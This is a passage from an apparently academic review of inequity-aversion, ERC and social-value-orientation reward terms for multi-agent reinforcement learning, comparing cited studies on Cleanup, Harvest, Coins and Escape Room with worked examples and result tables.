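The table also shows that smoothing changes the scale of the weights. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values and reported their best results for an envy weight of α = 5 and a guilt weight of β = 0.05. (One part of their appendix swaps the letters.) With a decay rate of 0.975, a steady reward of 1 per step builds up to a smoothed reward of 40, so an agent that keeps earning 1 more per step than everyone else would lose 40 × 0.05 = 2 per step to guilt. The weights are therefore not directly comparable to the human averages in Nunnari and Pozzi's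 meta-analysis, next to which they suggest extreme envy and almost no guilt.

If Hughes and colleagues used a similar rate, their β of 0.05 acts like a guilt weight of 2 on a lasting difference in earnings, twice Fehr and Schmidt's upper limit for people. By the same calculation, an α of 5 acts like an envy weight of 200. Copying weights between this formula and Fehr and Schmidt's original would therefore produce very different agents.

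### What guilt and envy did

Each agent learned separately with A3C, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward to expect from a situation and makes an action more likely when the result exceeds that estimate. Selfish A3C agents did badly as a group in both games. Hughes and colleagues then compared them with agents that had a guilt term in their reward and agents that had an envy term.

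Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected many more apples without relying on fines. Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning is the quickest way for a guilty agent to reduce its penalty, because it produces apples for the others. Envy didn't help, because fines make free-riding less attractive without making cleaning more attractive, and an agent that has never cleaned still has to discover that cleaning is useful.

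In Harvest, five guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones. The reward gap between two agents depends on which apples are near each of them, and this changes quickly, so guilt was a noisy signal of overharvesting. Envy worked much better, even when only one agent in five had it. The envious agent fined the others when they took too much, and they learned to leave enough apples for the patches to recover.

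An example shows why an envious agent would use the beam so readily. Suppose it eats an apple every ten steps, one neighbour eats one every five, and none of the other three agents is ahead of it. At a decay rate of 0.975, the smoothed rewards are about 4 and 8. With α = 5 and four other agents, the gap reduces the envious agent's reward by 5 per step. Fining the neighbour once reduces the envious agent's reward by 1 and lowers the neighbour's smoothed reward to −42. If both keep eating at the same pace, the neighbour takes about 100 steps to move ahead again, so the envious agent avoids roughly 500 in penalties. The neighbour needs 250 steps to earn back what it lost.

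Agents in groups with an envious member ate far more apples than selfish agents did, but Hughes and colleagues write that "huge amounts of collective resource" went on fines. The enforcer in Fehr and Schmidt's public goods game only has to threaten a fine, but learning agents can't reason about a threat in advance and learn only from fines they experience.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the inequity-averse agents earned a collective reward of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. It also reports that agents given a bonus for influencing others' actions scored higher, without needing to see each other's rewards.

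Hughes and colleagues also built three small games based on the dictator game, with two agents in separate rooms. In the first, an agent could press a button to send its remaining apples to the other. In the second, it could add apples to the other's room without reducing its own supply. Guilty agents pressed the button in both games much more often than selfish agents, which had no reason to press it. In the third, the agent with fewer apples could remove the other's uneaten apples. Envious agents did so, although they gained no apples by it. This is the kind of Pareto-damaging choice that envy produces in Test 2, and it comes from the same term that protected the apples in Harvest.

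### Early warning of long-run harm

The modified reward could change behaviour by making defection less profitable overall, as in Fehr and Schmidt's theory, and by changing when the consequences of an action affect the agent's reward. In Harvest, an agent that strips a patch gains immediately, and the shortage comes much later, after many other actions by all five agents. Working out which action caused the shortage is the problem of temporal credit assignment, which reinforcement learning handles poorly when the delay is long.

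Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion acts as an "early warning system" because agents are penalized soon after they free-ride or overharvest. In Cleanup, a guilty free-rider starts losing reward as soon as it earns more than the agents that are cleaning. In Harvest, an envious agent starts losing reward while others are overharvesting, and soon fines them.

In a test that delayed the inequity penalty, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup. In Harvest, envious agents policed the others effectively only when the envy signal coincided with the overharvesting.

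The experiment supports the claim that timing matters. Delaying the penalty leaves its total for a given course of play largely unchanged, so changing the totals wasn't enough for these agents to learn to cooperate. But any late signal is harder to learn from, so the experiment doesn't show that inequality is an especially good warning sign. In Harvest, a prompt penalty for picking the last apple in a patch might work just as well. An inequity term has the advantage that the designer doesn't need to know in advance which actions do the damage, but it penalizes a harmful action only if that action also puts someone ahead. If all five agents strip the patches at the same speed, their rewards stay equal and the penalty is zero.

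### Exploitation and other limits

Guilty agents are easy to exploit. If a selfish agent joins a group of them in Cleanup, it can collect apples while they clean. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this and note that guilt worked only when every agent in the group was guilty. A designer therefore also has to choose the mix of agent types, which the researchers expect to matter most in games where the players' outcomes are unequal.

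They also acknowledge that the term is based on smoothed past rewards, not on the rewards that agents' actions are likely to bring. In a game with a lot of luck, an agent may be ahead because it happened to be near some apples, and the term penalises it as much as if it had been greedy.

The 2018 conference version of the paper had a more cautious title, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In its public reviews, one reviewer asked why a designer who controls every agent wouldn't train them all to maximise the group's total reward. If the designer controls only some of them, the reviewer wrote, guilt seems a bad idea because it makes those agents exploitable. Another reviewer suspected that the authors had picked games that suited the method, but raised the paper's score after reading their reply.

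The exploitation objection is weaker against envy, since a single envious agent changed the behaviour of four others in Harvest. But a designer who relies on envy has to accept that fines reduce the agents' rewards, and without a punishment action, envious agents would have no comparable way to protect the apples.

Hughes and colleagues left open whether agents could evolve inequity aversion instead of having a designer add it. Wang and colleagues studied a broader version of this question by replacing the hand-set weights with a small neural network that turned all five agents' smoothed rewards into a bonus or penalty. Evolutionary theory predicts that selfishness will win if each agent evolves its own network and meets the others at random. Wang and colleagues therefore gave all five players in a game the same reward network and selected these networks by the group's total return, while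 still selecting each agent's policy by its own return. They report that this resolved the dilemmas. They also tried a version that used each agent's estimate of its future reward instead of the record of its past rewards.

The original term hasn't always worked for other researchers. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) used inequity aversion as a baseline in both games. In Harvest, the inequity-averse agents behaved much like selfish ones and left hardly any apples by the end of the game, although their rewards were highly equal. The good result in 2018 depended on an envious agent that learned to fine the others, so a different learning algorithm or different weights could be enough to lose it. Both studies gave every agent the same reward for an apple. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) drops this condition to test and repair the term.

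## Inequity aversion when agents are unequal or cannot see each other's rewards

The inequity-averse reward compares the agents' smoothed rewards directly. This makes sense if every agent earns the same reward for the same behaviour, so that a gap in reward reflects a difference in behaviour. Each agent must also be able to see everyone else's rewards. Robots with different hardware or owners would often fail to meet both conditions. Alper Demir and colleagues studied agents with unequal reward scales or abilities in *Fairness over Equality*. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) hid each agent's rewards from the others and had each agent estimate the others' rewards from their observed behaviour.

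### Why raw comparison punishes cooperators

Demir and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers. Prisoner B has a previous conviction, which adds five years to every sentence B can receive.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| A defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

This is still a dilemma for both players. But when B defects against a cooperating A, A gets three years and B gets five, so a raw comparison puts the exploited player ahead.

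Fehr and Schmidt's function then gives B the wrong incentive. If A cooperates, B's utility is −6 − 5α from cooperating and −5 − 2α from defecting. Defecting is better for B at every envy weight, and a larger weight makes it more attractive, because harming A narrows the gap. The guilt term has no effect on B, who is never ahead. In Test 1, where the payoffs are symmetric, a guilt weight of 0.4 was enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

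Demir and colleagues then trained agents in two longer games. In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent share a grid on which red and blue coins appear. An agent gains 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Agents cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour. Their version of Harvest has ten agents, and its beam removes the target from the game for 25 steps instead of reducing its reward. To make the agents unequal, the researchers gave half of them 0.5 per item and the other half 1.5. In Coins they scaled the losses as well, so the high-reward agent lost 3 when the other agent took a coin of its colour, and the low-reward agent lost 1.

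Selfish agents in Coins took every coin they could reach, and their losses cancelled their gains. The original inequity-averse term produced some cooperation but worked poorly on the high-reward agent.

In Harvest, the low-reward agents under the same term stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. The envy penalty was large and depended mainly on other agents' earnings, which probably made it hard for a low-reward agent to learn that eating helped. Suppose all ten agents eat an apple every ten steps. At the study's envy weight (α = 3) and decay rate (0.891 per step), each low-reward agent loses about 1.5 per step to envy and earns 0.05 per step from apples. Standing still widens the gap, so it isn't the best response to the formula.

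Demir and colleagues also tried a penalty based on social value orientation (SVO). It grows as the ratio between an agent's smoothed reward and the others' average moves away from a target, in this case equality. In Harvest, low-reward agents learned to aim their beams at high-reward agents. Both types fired equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Removing a high-reward agent stops it from collecting rewards, which brings the ratio closer to equality even if that agent had been harvesting with restraint.

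### Three repairs

The first repair replaces each smoothed reward in the social term with its position in that agent's own range:

ê_i = (e_i − e_i^min) / (e_i^max − e_i^min),

where e_i^min and e_i^max are the lowest and highest smoothed rewards agent i has had so far. The agent's own reward r_i stays as it was. In the prisoners' example, each player's four outcomes become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Mutual cooperation puts both at 2/3, so neither loses anything to envy or guilt. If B defects against a cooperating A, B moves to 1 and A to 0. B saves one year and loses β to guilt, so B cooperates when β is at least 1. Since a rescaled gap can never exceed 1, this β is in different units from the one that Fehr and Schmidt keep below 1.

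The second repair multiplies each agent's envy weight α and guilt weight β by φ_i. Demir and colleagues argue that agents whose actions have larger effects should meet a higher standard. They chose the values of φ separately for each game. In Harvest, φ was 4 for low-reward agents and 6 for high-reward agents, which gave the high-reward agents an envy weight of 18 and a guilt weight of 0.3.

The third repair limits what each agent knows. An agent copies the current rescaled reward of any other agent within its 11-by-11 window. It estimates the reward of an agent out of sight by taking the most recent estimate held by an agent it can see. Information spreads from neighbour to neighbour and may be out of date when it arrives.

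With all three repairs, both agents in Coins learned to collect only coins of their own colour, and did so faster than under the original term. In Harvest, the low-reward agents became active again and zapping declined. The repaired SVO penalty no longer led low-reward agents to target agents with higher rewards.

The repairs also helped agents that differed in ability. When half the agents in Harvest had a wider beam, the original inequity-averse term raised everyone's returns but widened the gap between the two types. The repaired term closed that gap. In another version of Coins, each theft by one of the agents meant that only coins of that agent's colour appeared for the next 25 steps, and the other agent took most of them. The repaired agents reached full cooperation there much sooner.

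These results support the repairs in combination. Demir and colleagues never tested them one at a time, so the improvement in Harvest could be due as much to multiplying the weights by 4 or 6 as to rescaling. They also compared the local version only with an unrepaired version that used everyone's rewards, so it is unclear how much performance the agents lose by relying on local information.

### What rescaling assumes

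Rescaling treats each agent's best outcome so far as equal to every other agent's best, and each agent's worst as equal to every other agent's worst. This removes B's five extra years from the comparison, along with a threefold difference in pay. That is reasonable if the rewards differ only because the designer recorded them in different units, or if one robot is slower than another and no change in behaviour could close the gap.

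The assumption behind rescaling is a poor one when the unequal pay is itself unfair, because an agent at the top of a low range is then treated as equal to one at the top of a high range. Demir and colleagues motivate their approach with progressive taxation, but a progressive tax narrows the gap between rich and poor. The rescaled term does not penalize that gap as long as both sides are equally close to their own maximum.

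When the range is estimated from experience, an agent that others have always crowded out has a low maximum, so a poor result looks close to its full potential. One good spell also raises an agent's maximum permanently. Suppose an agent's smoothed reward has ranged from 0 to 4 and now stands at 4, which rescales to 1. If it strips a patch of apples and briefly reaches 12, a later return to 4 rescales to only 1/3. The agent then looks deprived because it once took too much, and neighbours penalised for being ahead will hold back.

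Similarly, in Coins, the agent whose thefts changed the colour of the coins had a wider reward range than its partner, because its defection led the partner to defect too. The ranges still settled early in training in all the games, and they clearly reflected the difference where rewards were unequal. A designer who knows each agent's possible rewards could set the range in advance so that it doesn't depend on history.

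Other papers handle inequality without a range. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) defines a fair utility on the logarithms of the agents' payoffs. Tripling an agent's pay adds a constant to its logarithm, so the pay scale doesn't affect which policy maximises a sum of logarithms. This removes differences in scale but not a fixed handicap such as B's five years, and it needs positive payoffs. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) builds the concern for fairness into a principal, a separate agent that offers contracts to the others. The principal learned to offer everyone the same linear contract, which equalised outcomes without reducing overall performance. This approach requires someone with the authority to set pay.

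### Judging others by one's own rewards

Even with local estimates, Demir and colleagues' agents must be given information about how well their neighbours are doing. Mohamed and colleagues remove that information. They note that there is no reason for cars from different manufacturers to report their objectives to one another, and that people judge how others are doing by imagining themselves in the same position.

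During training, each of their agents sees every agent's observations and actions but only its own reward. It trains a network, the reward model, to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then feeds another agent's observations and action into the same model to estimate the reward it would have received in that agent's place. This is also an estimate of the other agent's actual reward if both agents earn the same rewards for the same events.

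An agent that only cleans the river would stop seeing apple rewards and could forget how to recognise them, so each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps and keeps training on them. The social term also stays off for the first 20,000 steps, while the model learns.

An agent can know how others fare and still not help them. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained agents to maintain their own internal condition. The agents could learn to infer a partner's condition from its display of emotion, but they helped only when the partner's distress affected their own well-being. Mohamed and colleagues likewise combine their estimates with a social preference, and compare two places to put that preference.

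The reward version computes everyone's smoothed rewards from the estimates and adds the usual social term to the agent's own reward. Smoothed rewards look only backwards, however. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off, although apples are about to grow. Mohamed and colleagues therefore add a look-ahead, and agent i judges agent j by

x_ij(t) = e_ij(t) + wγV_i(o_j(t+1)),

where e_ij is i's estimate of j's smoothed reward and o_j(t+1) is what j observes next. V_i is i's critic, the part of its network that predicts future reward, and w brings that prediction to the same scale as the smoothed reward. In effect, i adds what it would expect to earn from j's position.

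The policy-update version does not change the reward or the critic. These agents learn with PPO, which, like A3C, makes an action more likely when its result exceeds the critic's prediction. Agent i scores its own step by this difference, and scores j's step the same way using i's own reward model and critic. A benevolent agent, one that gains when others do well, adds a multiple of the others' average score to its own, so an action that i took just before the others did unexpectedly well becomes more likely. An inequity-averse agent shifts weight from its own score to the scores of agents it is ahead of, and puts negative weight on the scores of agents that are ahead of it.

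### Escape Room and Clean Up

Mohamed and colleagues used Escape Room and their own versions of Cleanup and Harvest, called Clean Up and Commons Harvest. They tuned each learner separately for each game and then trained it from scratch in eight new runs.

In Escape Room, five agents choose at each step whether to stay, pull a lever or go to a door. Pulling the lever gives a reward of -1. If at least three agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and every agent at the door receives 10. The highest possible total reward is 17, when three agents pull the lever and two go to the door.

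Selfish agents never learned to pull reliably. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead reached 17, as they did with true rewards. Benevolent agents averaged 15.7 with the policy-update version, but stayed at zero with the reward version and no look-ahead. No agent had ever left through the door, so their reward models had no example of a reward to learn from. The critic already gave different values to some positions, which was enough to start cooperation.

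When the total is 17, the same three agents still lose reward in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues tried a ledger that tracks returns across episodes and gives less weight to the gains of an agent that has been ahead. With the ledger, the inequity-averse agents shared the lever work, and the poorest gained 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1. The total fell to 13.1 because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Exactly three agents pulled at the first step in 18 percent of episodes, the same rate as if each had chosen independently at random.

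For the other two games, Mohamed and colleagues report the total, the poorest agent's return and Nash welfare, a geometric mean of the agents' returns. For two agents that earn 150 each, Nash welfare is 150. If one earns 300 and the other nothing, it falls to about 16. These are the results in Clean Up with five agents:

| Learner | Apples collected | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
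| Selfish | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards in the policy update | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 178 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards in the policy update | 590 | 102 | 40 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards with look-ahead | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

The benevolent agents with true rewards split into eaters and cleaners. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning, while the two poorest did 96 percent of it. An apple adds the same amount to a benevolent reward whoever eats it, so the reward does not discourage this division. The inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead each took about a fifth of the apples and did a similar share of the work. Together they collected about 12 percent fewer apples than the benevolent agents, a difference within the variation between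 runs, and had almost four times the Nash welfare.

These agents also did better than inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards, which is surprising because an estimate can't contain more information than the reward itself. The look-ahead is the likely reason. With true rewards and no look-ahead, an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning. A strong guilt weight made these agents stop eating altogether, so tuning selected a weak one. Without the look-ahead, the agents with estimated rewards harvested about half as much, which was less than the agents with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues didn't report results for true rewards with a look-ahead in this setting, and that combination might have done as well or better.

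Inequity aversion did much worse when it was built into the policy update than when it was built into the reward. In the reward, it lowers an agent's return whenever the agent is ahead, so the agent learns to avoid being ahead. In the policy update, being ahead only changes whose scores count, which gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

### Failures in Commons Harvest and under a partial view

Commons Harvest has seven agents and the same costly fining beam as the 2018 study. Inequity aversion failed there.

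| Learner | Total reward | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 211 | 30 | 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 657 | 6 | 1 |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards in the policy update | 416 | 36 | 9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | −1,935 | 0 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards with look-ahead | 271 | 15 | 0 |
| Own reward rescaled, no concern for others | 302 | 42 | 31 |

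Only the beam can produce a total of −1,935. The agents could see at every step who was ahead, and envy gave them a reason to fire. The 95 percent interval is ±4,576, about what one disastrous run and seven runs near zero would produce. If so, the agents hit each other about 300 times per game in the bad run and hardly harvested in the others. In 2018, one envious agent among five was enough to protect the apples, whereas in this experiment all seven agents had the same preference.

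When agents had to estimate each other's rewards, tuning selected a weaker envy weight. This gave them little reason to fire, but they barely outperformed selfish agents, and the poorest agent in the group got almost nothing. With nine agents, their reward also collapsed, to −5,735, as did the rewards of nearly every other type of learner with a social preference.

The benevolent agents with true rewards produced a large total of 657, but one agent received about 560 of it. A control that only rescaled each agent's own reward had the highest Nash welfare, so high welfare in this game is not evidence that a social preference is working. Reward estimation was also weakest here, because the reward model relied on image features that the policy had learned for other purposes and because the beam's large penalty dominated its training.

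Mohamed and colleagues then restricted each agent's view to a 15-by-15 window. In Clean Up, the inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead went from 1,353 apples to none, although their estimates of others' rewards were as accurate as before, with a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99. Without the look-ahead, inequity-averse agents collected 111 apples using estimated rewards and 573 using true rewards. With it, they collected none in either case, so the look-ahead caused the collapse. The critic had to estimate another agent's prospects from a view it had never learned to value, and the agents reacted to gaps that didn't exist. The benevolent policy-update agents were unaffected, at about 1,280 apples. A designer who can't give agents a full view therefore shouldn't rely on the version that worked best in Clean Up with full views.

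The method also needs more information than the example of rival car makers suggests, because during training each agent receives everything the others observe. A manufacturer might guard its cars' camera feeds as closely as their objectives. Once trained, each agent acts only on its own observations.

An agent that estimates rewards this way and gets 0.5 per apple assumes that every other agent does too, so a neighbour that gets more per apple but eats the same number doesn't appear to be ahead. The comparison doesn't require knowing each agent's reward range, although differences in ability still affect it. Mohamed and colleagues tested a version of this in Clean Up by making apples worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest. The inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards still divided the apples almost equally, which left the two high-value agents with about twice the return.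 The lowest individual return was 224, compared with 117 when the agents saw the true rewards. But the agents that saw the true rewards didn't adjust for the difference in value either, possibly because their guilt weight was too weak, so the experiment can't show whether estimating rewards would mislead agents that would otherwise adjust.

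## Bolton and Ockenfels's ERC and rewards based on relative share

Bolton and Ockenfels compare a player's payoff with the total, whereas Fehr and Schmidt compare it with each of the other players' payoffs in turn. In *ERC* (Bolton and Ockenfels, 2000), they assume that people care about both how much money they receive and what share of the total it is. They use this to explain experiments that seem to be about fairness (the ultimatum and dictator games), reciprocity (the prisoner's dilemma and gift exchange) and competition (markets in which sellers undercut each other's prices). Some designers of learning agents have also used rewards that depend on relative share, though they took the idea from psychology and moral philosophy.

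### The motivation function

Bolton and Ockenfels call their utility function a motivation function. It has two arguments:

U_i = v_i(π_i, s_i).

The relative share s_i is π_i divided by the total payoff of all n players. Bolton and Ockenfels set s_i to 1/n when the total is zero, because the ratio is then undefined. Payoffs in their model can't be negative, so a total of zero means that every player gets nothing, which is an equal division.

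Bolton and Ockenfels leave the shape of v_i open and require only that it is smooth and meets a few conditions. For a fixed share, more money never lowers v_i. For a fixed amount of money, v_i is highest at a share of 1/n, and each further step away from that share lowers it by more than the last. People differ in how they trade money against share. In a dictator game, some would keep everything, others would split evenly, and the population includes every type in between. Players know how common each type is but not which type they are facing.

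For two players, Bolton and Ockenfels give an example:

U_i = aπ_i − (b/2)(s_i − 1/2)².

Here a is the weight on money and b is the weight on having an equal share. Choices depend only on the ratio b/a, which is zero for a selfish player.

Suppose a dictator divides $10. Each extra dollar kept adds the same amount of reward, but the loss from inequality grows with the square of the distance between the dictator's share and one half. The dictator therefore keeps a share of 1/2 + 10a/b, beyond which the extra inequality would outweigh the extra money. With b/a = 50, the dictator gives $3. With b/a = 100, the gift is $4, and with b/a at 20 or below, the dictator gives nothing. Fehr and Schmidt's linear function can produce an even split but not these intermediate gifts. With the example function, a dictator gives exactly half only if a is zero, yet many human dictators give half.

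In the ultimatum game, the rule for a zero total counts a rejection as an equal share, so it gives the responder a utility of 0. The responder accepts a smaller share s of $10 when

10as ≥ (b/2)(s − 1/2)².

With b/a = 50, the lowest acceptable offer is about $2.10. If the sum is $100, the same responder accepts anything above about $5 and would give nothing as dictator. The example function, with its fixed weights, therefore predicts that people are almost selfish when stakes are large, but the responders in the Indonesian experiment were not. The general motivation function can accommodate this result because it allows the trade-off between money and share to change with the total.

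### Comparing oneself with the average

A player's distance from an equal share is the same as their distance from the average payoff, divided by the total:

s_i − 1/n = (π_i − average payoff)/total payoff.

In ERC, how the others divide the rest makes no difference to a player's utility. Suppose three players have 4 each, and the second gives everything to the third, leaving them with 4, 0 and 8. The first player still has one third of the total, so ERC assigns that player the same utility as before. Fehr and Schmidt's function subtracts 2α for the first player's envy of the richer player and 2β for guilt about the poorer one.

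Werner Güth and Eric van Damme ran an experiment in which this difference matters. In their three-person version of the ultimatum game, a proposer divides a sum among themselves, a responder and a "dummy" who has no say. If the responder rejects the division, all three get nothing. In some rounds the responder saw the whole proposal, and in others only one person's part of it. Proposers gave the dummy very little, and responders hardly ever rejected a proposal for that reason.

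In *Strategy and Equity* (1998), Bolton and Ockenfels showed that ERC fits this result. A responder compares their own share with one third, so the dummy's treatment gives them no reason to reject. A proposer who cares about their own share also has no reason to favour the dummy. Giving money to either of the other two reduces that share by the same amount, but giving it to the responder makes acceptance more likely.

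The experiment is weaker evidence against Fehr and Schmidt's model. Suppose the sum is 120 and the proposer suggests 80 for themselves, 40 for the responder and nothing for the dummy. An ERC responder accepts because 40 is a third of the sum. In Fehr and Schmidt's function, the responder's utility is 40 − 20α − 20β. With β = 0.6, the responder rejects only if α is above 1.4, as it is for 10 percent of people in the 1999 distribution. If the proposer moves one unit to the dummy, the gap between them shrinks by 2 and the proposer's gap with the responder shrinks by 1. The move raises the proposer's utility only if β exceeds 2/3, and nobody in the 1999 distribution has a β that high. Both models therefore predict that the dummy will be neglected, and the result counts only against versions of inequity aversion with large weights.

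Van Damme drew a different lesson from the three-person game. In his contribution to *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* (van Damme, Binmore and colleagues, 2014), he writes that the game convinced him that context matters. He adds that even a model that fits the data may not explain them.

ERC also explains why competition drives prices to extremes. In the market game with nine proposers and one responder, an equal share is 0.1. A losing proposer gets 0, which is 0.1 below an equal share. Once the highest offer reaches 0.8, a proposer who outbids it keeps at most 0.2, which is at most 0.1 above an equal share. Winning then earns a proposer more money than losing and leaves it no further from an equal share, so proposers keep raising their offers.

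ERC is less convincing as an account of punishment because it includes other players' payoffs only through the total. In the earlier public goods example, the free-rider had 44 and three contributors had 24 each. Suppose one contributor pays 4 to remove 20 from someone else. The contributor's share of the total rises from 20.7 to 21.7 percent, whether the victim is the free-rider or another contributor. An agent with an ERC reward and a fining beam would likewise get no direct benefit from aiming at the agent that had taken too much rather than at another.

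Laboratory experiments have directly compared ERC with Fehr and Schmidt's model, but the two models also share some predictions that fail. Cox and Sadiraj (2005), in *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences*, gave dictators and recipients $10 each and tripled every dollar a dictator passed on. Any gift costs the dictator money and leaves them with less than the recipient, so both models predict that nobody gives, yet 19 of 30 dictators did.

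### The two test problems

In Test 1, the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and an equal share, for a utility of 3a. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, which is the whole total, so the share is 1 and the utility is 5a − b/8. Cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good when b/a is 16 or more. Against a defector, cooperating gives no money and a share of 0, for a utility of −b/8, while defecting gives a, so every player defects. As with Fehr and Schmidt's function, mutual defection is always an equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if both players care enough about equality.

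In Test 2, the equal option has a utility of 4a. The unequal option gives the chooser 5 out of 14, which is 1/7 below an equal share, so its utility is

5a − (b/2)(1/7)² = 5a − b/98.

The chooser refuses the larger payoffs only if b/a is above 98. A player with b/a between 16 and 98 cooperates with a cooperator in Test 1 and takes the larger payoffs in Test 2. Under Fehr and Schmidt's restriction that α is at least β, no player does both.

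The squared term makes this possible. Defecting in Test 1 puts the player 1/2 away from an equal share, while taking the larger payoffs in Test 2 puts the chooser 1/7 away. The distance is 3.5 times as large in Test 1, but the penalty is about 12 times as large. A chooser with b/a = 50 accepts only moderate inequality, though, and would take the option that pays both players 4 if the unequal option gave the other player 12 or more instead of 9.

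An ERC player still needs some trust to cooperate in Test 1. With b/a = 50, cooperating yields 4.25a more utility than defecting if the other player cooperates, but 7.25a less if the other player defects. The ERC player should therefore cooperate if the chance that the other will cooperate is above 63 percent. For the Fehr-Schmidt player with α = 1 and β = 0.6, the threshold was 6/7, or about 86 percent.

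### Social value orientation as a target share

Psychologists use social value orientation (SVO) to describe how people prefer to allocate resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists some of the motives it covers, from maximising one's own success or one's lead over others to maximising collective welfare or other people's benefit. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a reward for learning agents:

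U_i = r_i − w·|target angle − actual angle|.

The tangent of the actual angle is the other agents' average reward divided by the agent's own. The angle is 0° if the agent receives everything, 45° if it earns the same as the others' average, and 90° if it receives nothing while others earn something. The weight w scales the penalty for deviating from the target angle. McKee and colleagues compare smoothed rewards, as Hughes and colleagues did.

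This penalty belongs to the same family as ERC, although McKee and colleagues derived it from psychology and state it in angles. If T is the tangent of the actual angle, the other N − 1 agents together earn (N − 1)T times as much as agent i. Agent i's share of the total is therefore

s_i = 1/(1 + (N − 1)T).

Each angle from 0° to 90° corresponds to exactly one share, and an angle of 45° always means an equal share of 1/N. In a group of five, the conversion is:

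| Angle | Others' average, relative to own reward | Own share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 100% |
| 30° | 0.58 | 30% |
| 45° | 1 | 20% |
| 60° | 1.73 | 13% |
| 75° | 3.73 | 6% |
| 90° | own reward is zero | 0% |

An agent with a 45° target therefore resembles an ERC player. Its penalty, like ERC's, doesn't depend on how the others divide their part. But the penalty grows in proportion to the missed angle, whereas the ERC example uses a square, and this narrows the range of w in which the agent both cooperates in Test 1 and accepts the larger payoffs in Test 2. Defecting against a cooperator in Test 1 misses the target by 45° and gains 2, so the agent cooperates if w is at least 0.044 per degree. Taking the larger payoffs in Test 2 misses it by about 16° and gains 1, so the agent refuses them if w is above 0.063. The upper end of the range is only 1.4 times the lower end, compared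 with about 6 times in the ERC example.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play. They used Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a variant of Harvest in which the apples grow in clearly separate patches. In some populations every agent had the same target, either 0°, 45° or 90°. In others the targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°, with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. They trained four populations for each uniform target and 80 mixed populations for each game.

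They measured the agents' total reward and its equality, where 1 means that all agents earn the same and 0 means that one earns everything. These are the main results:

| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch: total | Equality | Cleanup: total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° (equal share) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
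| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The agents with the most ERC-like reward divided the apples in HarvestPatch almost equally but collected few. Their total was 13 percent higher than that of the selfish agents, which is less than the usual variation between selfish populations. In Cleanup they earned practically nothing, probably because an agent that cleans while others eat falls behind them, which raises its angle above its 45° target and reduces its reward. An agent with a target of 75° gains reward as it falls behind, until the others earn 3.7 times as much as it does.

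The weight w may also have contributed. McKee and colleagues chose w by testing altruistic populations and then used the same value for all agents, 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup. A different value might have suited the 45° agents better.

Uniform altruism produced a high total reward, but it was shared very unequally. When every agent has a target of 90°, each is penalised for earning reward itself, but the others' work produces no reward unless someone eats the apples. Most agents specialised in helping, and a few took nearly all the reward. McKee and colleagues therefore also compared the median agent's return, which a few agents with very high returns can't raise much. In HarvestPatch, it averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the averages were 14.4 and 4.2.

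They credit the diversity of targets for this. However, the comparison doesn't isolate diversity, because they trained no uniform population at 75°. The best mixed populations also had a more moderate target than the altruists, which alone might account for much of their success. Among mixed populations with high average targets, a wider spread slightly raised the median return in HarvestPatch but didn't significantly raise it in Cleanup.

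If five agents have targets of 75°, their target shares add up to only about 31 percent of the total. Actual shares must add up to 100 percent, so at least one agent always has more than its target and can reduce its penalty by helping the others. Five agents with targets of 45° can all avoid the penalty by earning the same amount, even if it is small.

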